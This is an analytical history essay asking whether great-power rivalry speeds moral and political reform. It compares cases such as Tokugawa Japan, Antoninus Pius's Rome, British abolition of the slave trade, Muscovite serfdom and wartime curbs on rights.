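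*Did aid promote democracy* (2015) offers a second possible explanation for the timing. It argues that donors in these years gave African governments more technical assistance, which the donors monitored closely and rulers could not easily divert to their supporters. With less patronage to hand out, rulers had to concede political rights to their opponents. This explanation does not require a credible threat to cut off aid, but it is compatible with Dunning's, since a donor that fears losing a client has little reason to monitor how that client spends its aid.

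China's rivalry with the West could again protect rulers from Western pressure to democratise, as the Cold War did. Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) reviews research on how donors bought influence during the Cold War and notes that scholars have begun to apply similar models to China's economic statecraft. One finding is that donors become less likely to pay as the price of a concession rises, and a second bidder would normally raise that price. In 2019 Gunitsky wrote that China preferred business partnerships and economic rewards to promoting its own system, though he doubted that this would last. On Dunning's reasoning, a ruler can avoid Western conditions by finding another source of money, whatever that source thinks about elections. His data end in 1997 and those of *Aid Is Not Oil* in 2010, so neither study can show how far Chinese money now helps rulers avoid these conditions.

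### Rivalry and the range of outcomes

For weaker states, these results contradict the simple claim that more competition between great powers means more reform. Rival powers protected their clients from pressure to reform, and democracy spread most easily when no hostile power could profit from a failed experiment. Imposing conditions from abroad, as Western powers did with Siam and Japan, seems to work better without rivalry.

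The evidence for two other channels is stronger. The tax evidence supports the idea that governments concede more to people whose service they need, at least where those people can vote. The regime waves support the idea that defeat discredits institutions, and that this loss of credibility can spread beyond the defeated country. Gunitsky also thinks that threats affect how hard a great power tries to shape other countries. The United States invested far more in Western Europe after 1945, when it faced the Soviet Union, than after 1918, when no great power threatened it.

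None of these studies tests whether a dominant power treats its own people worse once its rivals are gone, but they do show that much depends on which power dominates. In Boix's table, the best and worst orders for democracy are the two in which the leading powers had no ideological opponent of equal rank. The two orders with divided great powers fall in between. Rivalry seems to have narrowed the range of outcomes. Democracy did worse under it than when democracies dominated unopposed, but better than under the Holy Alliance. An unrivalled power's preferences can also change. Susan Hyde, who introduced the 2019 roundtable, thought that the American president was by then consistently undermining his own country's support for democracy abroad. On this evidence, a future hegemon would probably spread its own form of government, good or bad.

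## Comparison cases: reform in states without rivals

Voting data can show how a dominant power influences other countries' governments, but not how it treats its own people. If moral reform requires rivalry, a state without serious rivals will not reform, so one clear exception would refute the claim. It would not refute the weaker claim that rivals make reform quicker or more likely. States without rivals are hard to find, and the best candidate is Japan between about 1640 and Perry's arrival in 1853.

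### Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

The Tokugawa family took power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war. In the 1630s its shoguns forbade their subjects to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, mainly to keep out Catholic missionaries. Dutch and Chinese merchants still traded at Nagasaki, the Dutch had to report on events overseas, and two domains handled relations with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. But until Russian and then British ships began to appear around 1800, no foreign army threatened Japan, no foreign government set conditions for it, and hardly any Japanese could see how people lived elsewhere. Some 260 lords kept their own domains and soldiers, but the shogun was far stronger than any of them and did not let them fight one another.

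The shoguns did make moral reforms in these years. Samurai had once killed themselves on the battlefield when an enemy killed or captured their lord. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry of land and tourism, many of them kept up the custom in peacetime, even when a lord died of natural causes. Five vassals killed themselves after the third shogun, Iemitsu, died in 1651. His successor, Ietsuna, banned the practice in 1663, though the ban protected only the ruling class. Peace probably made the ban easier, because a government at peace benefits more when vassals live to serve the next lord.

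Tsunayoshi, shogun from 1680 to 1709, went much further with his "Laws of Compassion". His protection of dogs earned him the name Dog Shogun. University of Hawai‘i Press's summary of Beatrice Bodart-Bailey's *The Dog Shogun* describes laws that protected people too. Officials had to register pregnant women and young children to prevent infanticide, find homes for abandoned children and care for sick travellers. Registering dogs also had a practical purpose, since samurai kept large numbers of them, which endangered other people. Bodart-Bailey traces the laws to his mother, a greengrocer's daughter, who raised him largely outside the values of his class.

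The Japan Times (2020) points out that warriors of the time thought compassion unmanly, and that decades of peace had left them with little besides swagger. Buchanan and Powell would expect concern for strangers to grow as danger receded, and the shogun Tsunayoshi could hardly have imposed his compassion laws on an army he expected to need the next year. But peace had not persuaded the samurai to value compassion, and only Tsunayoshi had to be convinced for the laws to take effect.

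Tsunayoshi also used fear to enforce compassion. EBSCO's *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi* describes bans on eating animals and fish and on using leather. The leather ban probably hurt the outcastes who made it. From 1695 the shogunate, already short of money, built kennels in Edo, the largest of which eventually held more than 100,000 dogs. Some peasants began addressing dogs as "honorable lord dog" out of fear of the authorities.

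When Tsunayoshi died in 1709, his nephew Ienobu immediately repealed most of his Laws of Compassion. In 1883 Japan's Chamber of Elders wanted to do much the same to the new penal code, but the government refused because it needed the code for its treaty negotiations. Ienobu faced no such foreign pressure. The contrast suggests that foreign pressure may matter more for keeping an unpopular reform than for starting it.

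The campaigns against infanticide had a fiscal motive that did not depend on one ruler's character. The publisher's summary of Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (UC Press) describes parts of eighteenth-century eastern Japan where couples raised only two or three children. Parents who killed newborns thought they were being responsible to the rest of the family. As villages shrank, domain governments put up posters of child-murdering she-devils and offered to pay people to have more children. The governments wanted their populations to recover, and fewer peasants meant less tax. A ruler can therefore need his subjects' cooperation, and pay for it, without a foreign enemy.

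Outcaste status and judicial torture survived throughout Japan's isolation. Both were gone by 1879, 26 years after Perry arrived, which is the best evidence from Japan that foreign pressure speeds up reform. Comparison with Europe weakens this evidence somewhat, because Prussia and Russia competed with their neighbours throughout the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and still kept serfdom until the nineteenth. It was normal for states of the time to go two hundred years without abolishing a hereditary status, whether or not they had rivals.

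### Han China

Chinese emperors also softened the law when no foreign power was asking them to. The earliest well-known case is Emperor Wen of the Han dynasty's abolition of mutilation as a punishment in 167 BC. Ho's *Debates on Mutilating Corporal Punishments and Theories of Punishment* lists the penalties as tattooing the face, cutting off the nose, cutting off one or both feet, and castration. The rival kingdoms of the Warring States period used them while fighting for survival, and the Qin dynasty kept them after conquering the others.

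In the traditional story, as Ma (2024) retells it, a physician named Chunyu Yi was accused of serious crimes in the kingdom of Qi and was on his way to the capital to face mutilation. His daughter Tiying followed him and petitioned Emperor Wen to make her a government slave instead of punishing her father. Wen was moved, ended the mutilating punishments and set fixed terms for hard labour. In his edict, as the Han histories preserve it, he blames his own failure to teach the people and objects that mutilation leaves a person who wants to reform with no way to do so.

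Ho lists the substitutes as penal servitude, hard labour and beating, and the beatings killed so many people that the next emperor reduced the number of strokes. Castration soon returned, and the historian Sima Qian suffered it under Emperor Wu, about seventy years after Wen's edict. Ho reports that for several centuries some officials called for the old punishments to be restored, partly on the grounds that there was now no suitable punishment between a beating and death.

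Han China had rivals in 167 BC. The Xiongnu, a nomad confederation to the north, took regular payments from Wen and raided deep into his territory the following year. Some of the kingdoms inside the empire were strong enough to rebel in 154 BC. But Wen could not have expected that sparing criminals' feet would help him against the Xiongnu, and nothing in the story connects the reform to them. The case shows that a ruler with rivals may reform for unrelated reasons.

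### Rome under Antoninus Pius

Antoninus Pius, who ruled from 138 to 161, came closer to having no rivals. Parthia was the only large state on Rome's borders, and it did not go to war with Rome until after he died.

Roman masters had long held the power of life and death over their slaves. *The Institutes of Gaius*, a Roman legal textbook written around the end of Antoninus Pius's reign, records two limits that the emperor set on this power. A master who killed his own slave without good reason became as liable as if he had killed somebody else's. If slaves fled from cruelty to a temple or a statue of the emperor, officials had to investigate and could force the master to sell them.

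Antoninus's motive is open to dispute. History and Archaeology Online's *The Legal Status of Roman Slaves* argues that the law protected slaves as valuable property, though the philosopher Seneca had urged humane treatment on moral grounds a century earlier. Gaius supports the property explanation when he compares cruel masters with spendthrifts, whom the law barred from managing their own estates. Antoninus told a provincial governor that masters' power should remain intact, but that it was in their own interest for slaves with just complaints to get help.

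One would expect an emperor to address slave owners that way, whatever he thought. *Niewolnik jako podmiot ochrony prawnej w rzymskim prawie karnym publicznym*, a Polish study of slaves in Roman criminal law, argues from the wider body of rules that the state was protecting slaves as human beings. It cites bans on killing and abusing them, castrating them, and forcing them into prostitution or gladiatorial fights. The right to take refuge at a statue supports this argument, because a law meant only to preserve property would not have needed to give slaves a way to complain.

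The limits on masters lasted, and Justinian's lawyers repeated them in 533 in a textbook modelled on that of Gaius. Slavery also lasted, and a slave with a grievance still had to reach a statue of the emperor and convince an official.

### The Yongzheng emperor and the "mean" households

Qing China classed some families as "mean", a hereditary rank below commoners. They included some hereditary servants, boat people on the southern coast, and musician households in the north, who often had to sell sex as well as perform. They could not marry commoners or sit the civil service examinations. From 1723 the Yongzheng emperor told officials to register several of these groups as commoners if they gave up their degrading work. He justified this as moral improvement that would let people whose ancestors had fallen into disgrace become respectable.

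Owners kept their slaves after this reform, and the Qing restricted slavery only in 1910. The Chinese Text Project, an online library of Chinese texts, therefore overstates the reform by describing it as emancipating slavery. The new commoners also remained unequal. Later rules made their families wait several generations before any member could sit the examinations, and their neighbours continued to despise them, as the neighbours of Japan's outcastes did after 1871.

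A need for revenue explains this reform less convincingly than it explains the Japanese decree of 1871, because the emperor moved the head tax onto land, so an extra commoner without land brought in little. The bureaucratic and fiscal reforms described in *The Yung-cheng Reign* (Zelin 2008) might suggest that he wanted more taxpayers, but he may have cared more about order and uniform rules than about money.

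The Dzungars, a Mongol people in the north-west, destroyed a Qing army in 1731, but by then they could no longer threaten Beijing. The first of the edicts came in 1723, eight years before that defeat. Within its region, the Qing empire was about as secure as Rome had been under Antoninus.

### Britain after the loss of America

Britain had powerful rivals when it abolished its slave trade in 1807, but after 1815 no other navy could match its own. It then spent half a century trying to stop other countries' slave trades.

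By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was wrong, but almost nobody did anything about it. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of abolition, argues in the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution changed this. Nobody with power had wanted to discuss slavery, because it suited everyone in the empire except the enslaved. The conflict made it politically useful to discuss, as American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. The Omohundro Institute (2006), summarizing Brown's book *Moral Capital*, adds that the war made Britons anxious about what kind of nation and empire they had.

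Brown claims only that the Revolution created the conditions for abolitionism, not that it caused it. He doubts that London could have regulated slavery while it still ruled the mainland colonies. The colonists had revolted over the Tea Act, even though it lowered a duty, and would hardly have accepted rules on how to treat their slaves.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape describe a more direct link between the lost American war and the movement to abolish the slave trade. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and believed that God punished whole nations. Quakers asked in a 1783 pamphlet whether such a great iniquity could go unpunished, and many people saw the loss of America as the punishment. Defeat at Jena had discredited Prussia's generals, but defeat in America made religious people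 in Britain look for the sin behind it. Abolishing the slave trade would not have won the war, so defeat can lead to reform in this way even when the reform does not make the state stronger.

Britain's next war, against revolutionary France, held back the abolition of the slave trade. In 1791–92 abolitionists had sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, and the House of Commons had voted for abolition, but the Lords shelved the bill. After the war began, France abolished slavery in its colonies, and British conservatives came to see any reform as a step towards revolution and abolition as a French idea. Between 1795 and 1805 abolition bills narrowly failed in the Commons six times.

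After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, British abolitionists could present their cause as proof that Britain was better than France. The victory at Trafalgar in 1805 also made Britain safer. The rivalry that had delayed abolition for more than a decade thus helped it pass.

### The wartime case for the act of 1806

In March 1806, according to Hansard, the attorney general introduced a bill in which "humanity and sound policy were united". British ships were carrying slaves to the colonies of neutral and enemy states, sometimes through the Danish islands. Those colonies made Britain's rivals rich and trained their sailors, and when peace came Britain might have to return the ones it had captured, so it made no sense to supply them with labour. The historian Christer Petley notes that naval affairs were central to the debate on colonial slavery, so members of parliament would take this argument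 seriously.

The bill's opponents also appealed to the war. In the debate of 1 May, also recorded in Hansard, one of them put the loss to British manufacturers at two to three million pounds a year, at a time when the enemy had almost closed northern Europe to British goods. Others said that the Americans would take over the trade without the rules that Parliament had imposed on British slave ships. One member warned that "what was given up here would be adopted elsewhere." The bill passed by 35 votes to 13.

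The law, *An Act to prevent the Importation of Slaves*, gives expediency as its purpose and does not mention humanity. From January 1807 British subjects could not carry slaves to foreign colonies, or lend money for that trade or insure it. The penalty was £50 for each slave. Planters in the captured colonies could still import up to three slaves a year for every hundred they already had, to replace those who died.

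Kaufmann and Pape call the argument from national interest "a thin pretense that fooled no one". When a critic in the Lords accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of using the bill to bring in abolition by stealth, he replied that he would be glad if it were true. But only 48 of the 658 members of the Commons voted, so the vote is weak evidence of what the absent members believed. Some may have stayed away because the bill looked like a war measure, in which case the pretence was useful even if everybody at the debate saw through it. Parliament banned the rest of the British slave trade the next year.

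### What suppression cost

British ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Britain gave up the first business and lost much of the second. By 1850 its share of sugar production had fallen to 15%. Kaufmann and Pape estimate the cost to Britain from 1808 to 1867 as a yearly average:

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
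|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%. The difference from the stated total equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies for the slave trade. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease.

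Nearly all of this is income that Britain would have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and use their labour. The loss is real, but it is a smaller sacrifice than the total suggests, since a state that stops profiting from a crime gives up something it had no right to. The patrols were cheap, as the navy, the diplomats and the courts together account for about 3% of the total in the table. The historian Alan Lester describes how campaigners for a memorial used Kaufmann and Pape to present the patrols as the most expensive moral action in modern history, with newspapers putting the cost as high as £50 billion in today's money.

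The compensation was a heavier burden at the time than its average suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts the £20 million that Parliament granted slave owners in 1833, to free more than 800,000 people, at about 5% of a year's output.

### Strength at sea and motives at home

Marginal Revolution also summarizes a paper on the patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their height, around 1850, the patrols used over 14% of the navy's fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but by Kaufmann and Pape's averages, slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Slavers changed flags to evade the patrols. In 1846 Parliament ended the extra duties on foreign sugar, which raised the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

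Britain's campaign against the slave trade succeeded by coercing weak states. Britain began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours, after which Brazil enforced its ban. Britain backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and again, off Cuba, in 1858. France suspended its search agreement in 1845 because the French public suspected that the patrols were a cover for British control of the sea. Britain could impose its moral view only where no strong rival stood in the way, and the same was true of the conditions that Western powers later set for Siam.

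Brown thinks that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British power, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. Denmark is a partial exception. It decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, before Britain did, but largely because its officials expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then pressure smaller states.

Rivalry does not explain why Britain continued its costly campaign against the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to elections. After the reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither party dared to offend them. Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on withdrawing the anti-slavery patrols and found that ideology best explained support for keeping them. Concern for Britain's reputation also played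 some part. Britain had publicly opposed the slave trade for decades by 1850, when the argument that withdrawal would damage national prestige helped defeat an attempt to end the patrols.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that the Dissenters cared mainly about redeeming England and had little respect for African ways of life. Figueroa and Fouka, by contrast, found from petitions, votes and speeches that support for abolition was strongest in manufacturing areas, and that the industrialists who backed it earned less from slavery and held more universalist values than the old elite. These findings are compatible if the two studies looked at different parts of the same coalition, but they make it hard to say which motive Britain would have lacked in another century.

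### How far the comparison goes

Each of these states had some rivals, and only Japan, Rome and Qing China had few enough to test the claim. All three carried out reforms, so rivalry is not strictly necessary. But the reforms were modest compared with the end of serfdom. They limited what masters could do or raised a small group by one rank, and the most ambitious, Tsunayoshi's, mostly ended when he died.

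These cases were also chosen with hindsight. Historians remember Emperor Wen because he ended punishment by mutilation, while secure emperors who changed nothing are easily overlooked. Comparing secure states with threatened ones requires the number of reigns as well as the number of reforms. A fair test would start with every ruler who faced no serious threat over some period, and then look for reforms.

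Even then, other things would vary along with security. Safe states tend to be richer, and Figueroa and Fouka's evidence suggests that new wealth and new values arrived in the same British towns. Britain's naval supremacy also coincided with a religious revival whose members believed that God would punish the country for slavery, and there is no equally strong naval power without Dissenters for comparison.

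## Contrary cases: rivalry that deepened bondage and repression

Muscovy, the state that grew into Russia, tied its peasants to the land to keep its cavalry in the field against dangerous neighbours, so the serfdom that Alexander II abolished in 1861 was largely a product of war. Rome, by contrast, limited masters' power over their slaves when it had almost nobody to fear.

### Muscovy's cavalry and the law of 1649

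Sixteenth-century Muscovy was a poor country with strong enemies, above all the Crimean Tatars, Poland-Lithuania and Sweden. It could not pay its cavalrymen much, so it gave each an estate in return for service, and its peasants supported him. But peasants who disliked their terms could move to the empty land in the south or to a richer landlord who wanted more workers.

In *Codification of Russian Serfdom*, DeHart (2022) traces how the state gradually stopped peasants from leaving their landlords. The first limits came out of a civil war within Muscovy. Between 1433 and 1450 a prince allied with Moscow let the peasants of two monasteries leave only in the weeks before and after Saint George's Day, 26 November, probably to keep the monasteries loyal to the grand prince against his rivals for the throne. The law code of 1497 extended this rule to all peasants and required them to give notice,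 settle their debts and pay an exit fee. The later steps mostly followed complaints from the cavalry.

| Year | Rule | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1581 | No peasant may leave that year; renewed annually | Peasants had fled the cavalrymen's estates amid the chaos of Ivan the Terrible's reign |
| 1592 | No peasant may leave until further notice | The yearly bans had become routine |
| 1597 | Landlords may reclaim peasants who fled within the last five years | Runaways were still leaving |
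| 1607 | The limit rises to 15 years, with fines for sheltering runaways | Civil war and foreign invasion |
| 1637 and 1642 | The limit, back at five years by 1613, rises to nine and then 15 | Taxes for a war with Poland had set off new flight |
| 1649 | No time limit, and the state must recover runaways | Riots in Moscow and other cities in 1648 |

The time limit on reclaiming runaway peasants mattered because a great landowner could hide a runaway until it expired, while a cavalryman away on campaign could hardly search for one. To deter landlords from hiding runaways, the law of 1607 made a landlord who had sheltered a peasant for four years pay ten rubles to the tsar and twelve to the peasant's former lord. According to DeHart, the law did little good because peasants ignored it.

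The war with Poland over Smolensk in 1632–34 is the clearest case of rivalry deepening bondage. The government raised taxes to pay for the war, and the increase fell mostly on peasants, many of whom fled. The cavalrymen then petitioned the tsar because they could not serve without peasant labour, and he gave them more time to hunt for runaways. Richard Hellie, whose 1971 book DeHart calls the definitive history of the subject, stressed the state's concern for these cavalrymen. Andreski thought that people who bear arms can demand something in return, and the Muscovite cavalrymen demanded the bondage of peasants.

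Foreign war explains the final step of Russian enserfment less well than the earlier ones. Barkey and Batzell, in *Comparisons across Empires*, argue that enserfment helped the state calm political tensions after the rebellion of 1648 and united landholders behind the autocracy. The cavalry had wanted the time limit on reclaiming runaway peasants abolished for years, but the government gave way when it also feared unrest in its own towns.

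Muscovy was already replacing this cavalry when it passed the law. Between the 1630s and the 1660s it raised Western-style regiments and filled them with conscripts who served for life. If military need had been the only reason for serfdom, the state could have loosened it. But the cavalrymen kept their peasants, and their service estates gradually became family property. The great landowners, who had once gained from runaways, came to share the cavalrymen's interest in serfdom. Serfdom lasted for about two centuries after the army that had required it became obsolete. Harmful responses to rivalry, like good ones, can outlast the threat because the people who benefit defend them.

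### Peter the Great and Stalin

*Service State*, an encyclopedia entry, describes three "service class revolutions" in Russian history, in which rulers who perceived a serious foreign threat put land, labour and capital at the state's disposal. The first began around 1480 and created the Muscovite cavalry. Peter the Great and Stalin led the other two. According to the entry, this kind of state saved Russia from conquest.

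Peter's reforms, like Alexander II's, followed a defeat. In 1700 a much smaller Swedish army routed Peter's troops at Narva. İşçi (2016), reviewing historians of the period in *Making Sense of Russian Imperialism*, agrees with James Cracraft that the defeat persuaded Peter to reform far more than the army. Peter founded technical schools and rebuilt the government, and in 1721 he won the war against Sweden.

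Peasants bore the burden of this victory. From 1705 the state drafted recruits nearly every year, and in 1724 it began to collect the soul tax, a fixed sum for every male peasant and townsman, to support the army. Landlords had to see that their serfs paid, which gave them more reason to control where the serfs went. Peter also abolished slavery by turning slaves into serfs, mainly because slaves had paid no tax.

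Serfdom even seemed to make conscription easier. İşçi quotes the historian Michael Roberts, who wrote that rulers thought conscription safe only where peasants "had been reduced to a real serfdom". In the 1850s Miliutin argued that serfdom prevented Russia from building the army it needed. Both views may have been right. Peter took men for life, so they never came home with military training, whereas Miliutin wanted to train men for a few years and send them back. The rivalry was much the same in 1700 and 1856, but the most effective kind of army had changed, and free peasants had become more valuable to the state.

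In February 1931 Stalin addressed a conference of Soviet industrial managers (*The Tasks of Business Executives*, 1931). They had just promised to raise output by 45% that year, after raising it by 25% in 1930, short of the target of at least 31%. Some had asked whether the pace could slow a little. Stalin replied that foreigners had always beaten Russia because it was backward, listing them from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had to catch up in ten: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

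In a 1931 speech to industrial managers, Stalin listed the foreign powers that had beaten Russia, including the British and French, who won the Crimean War. That defeat had helped persuade Alexander II to free the serfs, and Stalin used it to justify driving their grandchildren harder. The government had begun forcing peasants into collective farms, where it could take their grain to feed the towns and pay for foreign machinery. Stalin told the managers that state and collective farms already supplied half of the grain that reached the market. In 1932–33 the seizures helped to cause a famine that killed millions. From the end of 1932 most collective farmers could not get the internal passport they needed to live in a town, and peasants called the system a second serfdom.

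Stalin also linked the foreign threat to enemies at home. He told the managers that engineers trained before the revolution turned to sabotage easily, partly because enemies abroad kept making them "offers". He cited two trials of such engineers, both based on fabricated evidence.

The best argument for Stalin's policy is that Germany invaded in June 1941, a little over ten years after the speech, and Soviet factories armed the country that did most to defeat it. But Hitler was not yet in power in February 1931, so Stalin cannot have foreseen that war. He was urging managers to work harder, and he told them that their duty to the world's workers ranked above their duty to Soviet ones, so defence was not his only aim. The famine also killed people who could have worked and fought, and economic historians still dispute whether collectivization sped up industrial growth. The Soviet Union had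 dangerous rivals, but that does not show that it needed to treat its peasants as it did.

### Armies and parliaments

In the early twentieth century the German historian Otto Hintze argued that a state's position among its neighbours shaped its constitution. Land powers surrounded by rivals needed standing armies, which their rulers could also use at home. An island could rely on a navy, which is of little use for collecting taxes from farmers. Downing (2020) develops this idea in *The Military Revolution and Political Change*, first published in 1992. He argues that medieval western Europe had assemblies and legal rights that could have led to liberal democracy. After about 1500, armies grew much larger and more expensive. States that had to pay for them from domestic resources lost these institutions, while states with natural defences, foreign money or allies could keep them.

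Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussia, is the standard example of rivalry that deepened bondage. In 1653 its Estates, an assembly dominated by nobles, granted Elector Frederick William money for six years. In return he confirmed the nobles' exemption from taxes and their control over their peasants. Two years later he used a war between Sweden and Poland as a reason to ask for more, and the Estates refused because they thought the war was not their concern. He collected the new taxes anyway, using the army that their first grant had helped fund, and the Estates never recovered their power. The edict of October 1807, issued after the defeat at Jena, therefore undid part of the bargain that Frederick William had made to build his army.

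England's kings had less leverage over Parliament. Charles I asked Parliament for war money five times between 1625 and 1629 and got it only twice, because no foreign army was close enough to frighten the members. James II raised a large army without Parliament's consent, but he lost his throne in 1688 when opponents backed an invasion by William of Orange.

Two recent studies test the argument statistically. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) covers 101 territories in nine western European monarchies from 1500 to 1800. In these monarchies, parliament granted taxes for war but could not control how the ruler spent them or audit the accounts. Parliaments therefore hesitated to pay, which became dangerous as victory came to depend more on money. Either the ruler had to take over taxation or parliament had to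 take over spending. The paper counts 193 major reforms that aimed to reduce parliaments' power to tax and 76 that aimed to reduce rulers' power to spend. By 1789 more than half of the territories had become absolutist, with the ruler controlling both taxation and spending, while parliament controlled both in 10%.

When a territory's ruler had been at war throughout the previous decade, the yearly chance of a reform against parliament's taxing power was 3.6 percentage points higher than if he had not fought at all. Starting from a chance close to zero, this adds up to about three in ten over ten years. Cox and colleagues compared each territory with itself over time and controlled for defeats, economic development and the abilities of individual rulers. But rulers usually chose their wars, and one who wanted more power may have been more willing to fight. Cox and colleagues attribute the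 rulers' greater success to their ability to act alone and divide their opponents. Even so, all but one absolutist monarchy had to let regional parliaments or towns control much of the spending to get money for war.

Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, deal better with the problem that rulers choose their wars. They studied 2,230 towns in central Europe, of which 863 had troops in them during the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48. Exposure to troops made a town's regional parliament 67% more likely to disappear. It also made direct taxation by the ruler much more common and doubled the number of soldiers who came from the exposed towns.

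Troops might have marched through places that were already changing, so Bosshart and Weigand used military letters and maps to work out the quickest routes between the fortresses that armies wanted to take. A town near one of these routes was likely to see troops whatever its politics. This method gave similar results. The effect came mainly from towns where the troops were allied with the local ruler. Rulers organized supplies to keep friendly armies from plundering, and after the war they used the same officials and taxes to govern without parliament. Nobles increasingly took posts in the ruler's army.

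The Imperial High Court, which heard subjects' complaints throughout the Holy Roman Empire, made a difference. In towns that had previously sued their ruler there, exposure to troops did not make the loss of parliament more likely. To check that this was not just because assertive towns were more likely to sue, Bosshart and Weigand used the unexpected deaths of judges whom people had to consult before bringing a case. These deaths made the court harder to reach.

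Both studies measure the fate of assemblies that represented mainly nobles, clergy and towns, so a parliament's survival did not necessarily help the peasants. The London Review of Books' review of Thomas Ertman's *Birth of the Leviathan* describes how Polish and Hungarian nobles used strong assemblies to block their kings from building up the state, even under grave military threat. Hungary fell to Ottoman armies, Poland ceased to exist as a state, and in both countries the nobles increased their privileges. In Britain, by contrast, wars after 1689 produced a large and efficient bureaucracy under a strong Parliament. Ertman attributes the difference to which institution came first. Poland and Hungary already had powerful assemblies when their kings tried to build an administration, so the nobles could block it. England had a centralized administration two hundred years before Parliament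 emerged, so Parliament could not prevent one and tried to reform it instead.

War had also helped to create parliaments. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2024), in *Window of Opportunity*, found that medieval rulers at war were more likely to establish them, but only after their countries had self-governing towns. *War and the Rise of Parliaments* (2022) uses a model to argue that a monarch gives way to parliament only while facing a threat to survival, and only if neither too strong nor too weak. Some historians doubt that absolute rule and standing armies were linked at all. Parrott and Ágoston (2025), in *The standing army*, call the link "supposed" in their comparison of France and Brandenburg-Prussia. War seems to have strengthened whoever already had the better bargaining position, and after 1500 that was usually the ruler.

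### Rights withdrawn under threat

Governments without serfs also took rights away in wartime. In June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed the Espionage Act, which made it a crime to obstruct recruitment. An amendment in 1918 extended the law to disloyal language about the government or the flag. That year a court sentenced Eugene Debs, a Socialist who had run for president four times, to ten years in prison for a speech against the war. The government wanted willing soldiers, so it punished people who might discourage them. The same war also widened rights. In 1918 President Wilson urged the Senate to give women the vote as a war measure. Congress repealed the 1918 amendment after the war, and the next president released Debs, but the original act is still in force.

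In 1925 Japan's parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 25. In the same session it passed the Peace Preservation Law, which set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for joining a group that aimed to change the form of the state or abolish private property. A perceived foreign threat contributed to the law, because the government had just opened diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union and feared that communism would spread among the new voters. In 1928 the government added the death penalty for leaders of groups that aimed to change the form of the state. European governments had responded to the fear of Bolshevism with shorter working hours as well as policing, but Japan relied mainly on policing. The law lasted until 1945, when the Allies ordered its repeal after defeating Japan.

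Governments inflicted the worst abuses on minorities they linked to the enemy. In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from military areas. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, but it did nothing comparable to German or Italian Americans as a group, so prejudice must have influenced which people the government thought dangerous. Congress apologized and authorized compensation in 1988.

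The Ottoman government went much further. In the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 it lost nearly all its remaining European land to Christian states that had once been its provinces. Hundreds of thousands of Muslim refugees arrived with stories of massacre and expulsion. In January 1913 the Committee of Union and Progress, a nationalist party, seized full control of the government. Its leaders feared that the Armenians, whose homeland lay on the Russian border, would break away next. In February 1914, under Russian pressure, they agreed to let foreign inspectors supervise reforms in the Armenian provinces.

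The Ottoman leaders cancelled the agreement after they entered the First World War on Germany's side. In the winter of 1914–15 Russia destroyed an Ottoman army at Sarıkamış, and the leaders blamed Armenian treachery. From the spring of 1915 they deported the Armenian population towards the Syrian desert, and soldiers, gendarmes and irregulars killed many on the way. Perhaps a million people died, and some estimates are considerably higher. The army also disarmed its own Armenian soldiers and killed many of them.

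Historians disagree about whether the Committee of Union and Progress planned the Armenian genocide before the war or decided on it during the fighting. Ottoman defeat did not lead to a wider grant of rights, as defeat had in Prussia. Foreign pressure also made things worse for the Armenians. Since 1878 the European powers had demanded reforms on their behalf but had done little to protect them, and the demands made them look like friends of the enemy. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that danger from outsiders narrows moral concern.

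### Willing or captive people

Rulers under threat were more likely to free people if they needed something that force could not supply. The Prussian reformers wanted soldiers who would not desert and farmers who would rebuild a ruined country on their own initiative. Muscovy's cavalrymen needed grain and labour at a fixed place, and Stalin needed grain he could seize. Force is a fairly effective way to get grain and labour from people who cannot leave.

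Empty land also mattered. In 1649 peasants free to move could settle on the southern frontier, so a landlord who lost control of them also lost their labour. By the nineteenth century central Russia was crowded, and freed peasants with small plots still had to work for their old landlord or rent from him. The elite therefore had less to lose from emancipation in 1861 than two centuries earlier, a difference that rivalry alone does not explain.

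Reform also takes time to strengthen a state. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state can field 100,000 men, and that freeing its serfs would cut this to 80,000 for five years and then raise it to 130,000. A ruler who expects an invasion next year has a military reason to keep the serfs, while one who expects ten years of peace has a military reason to free them. This may be why Prussia and Russia reformed after signing a peace, while Ottoman leaders deported and massacred Armenians during a war. But Stalin thought he had ten years and still chose force, so expecting time to prepare is not enough to make a ruler choose reform.

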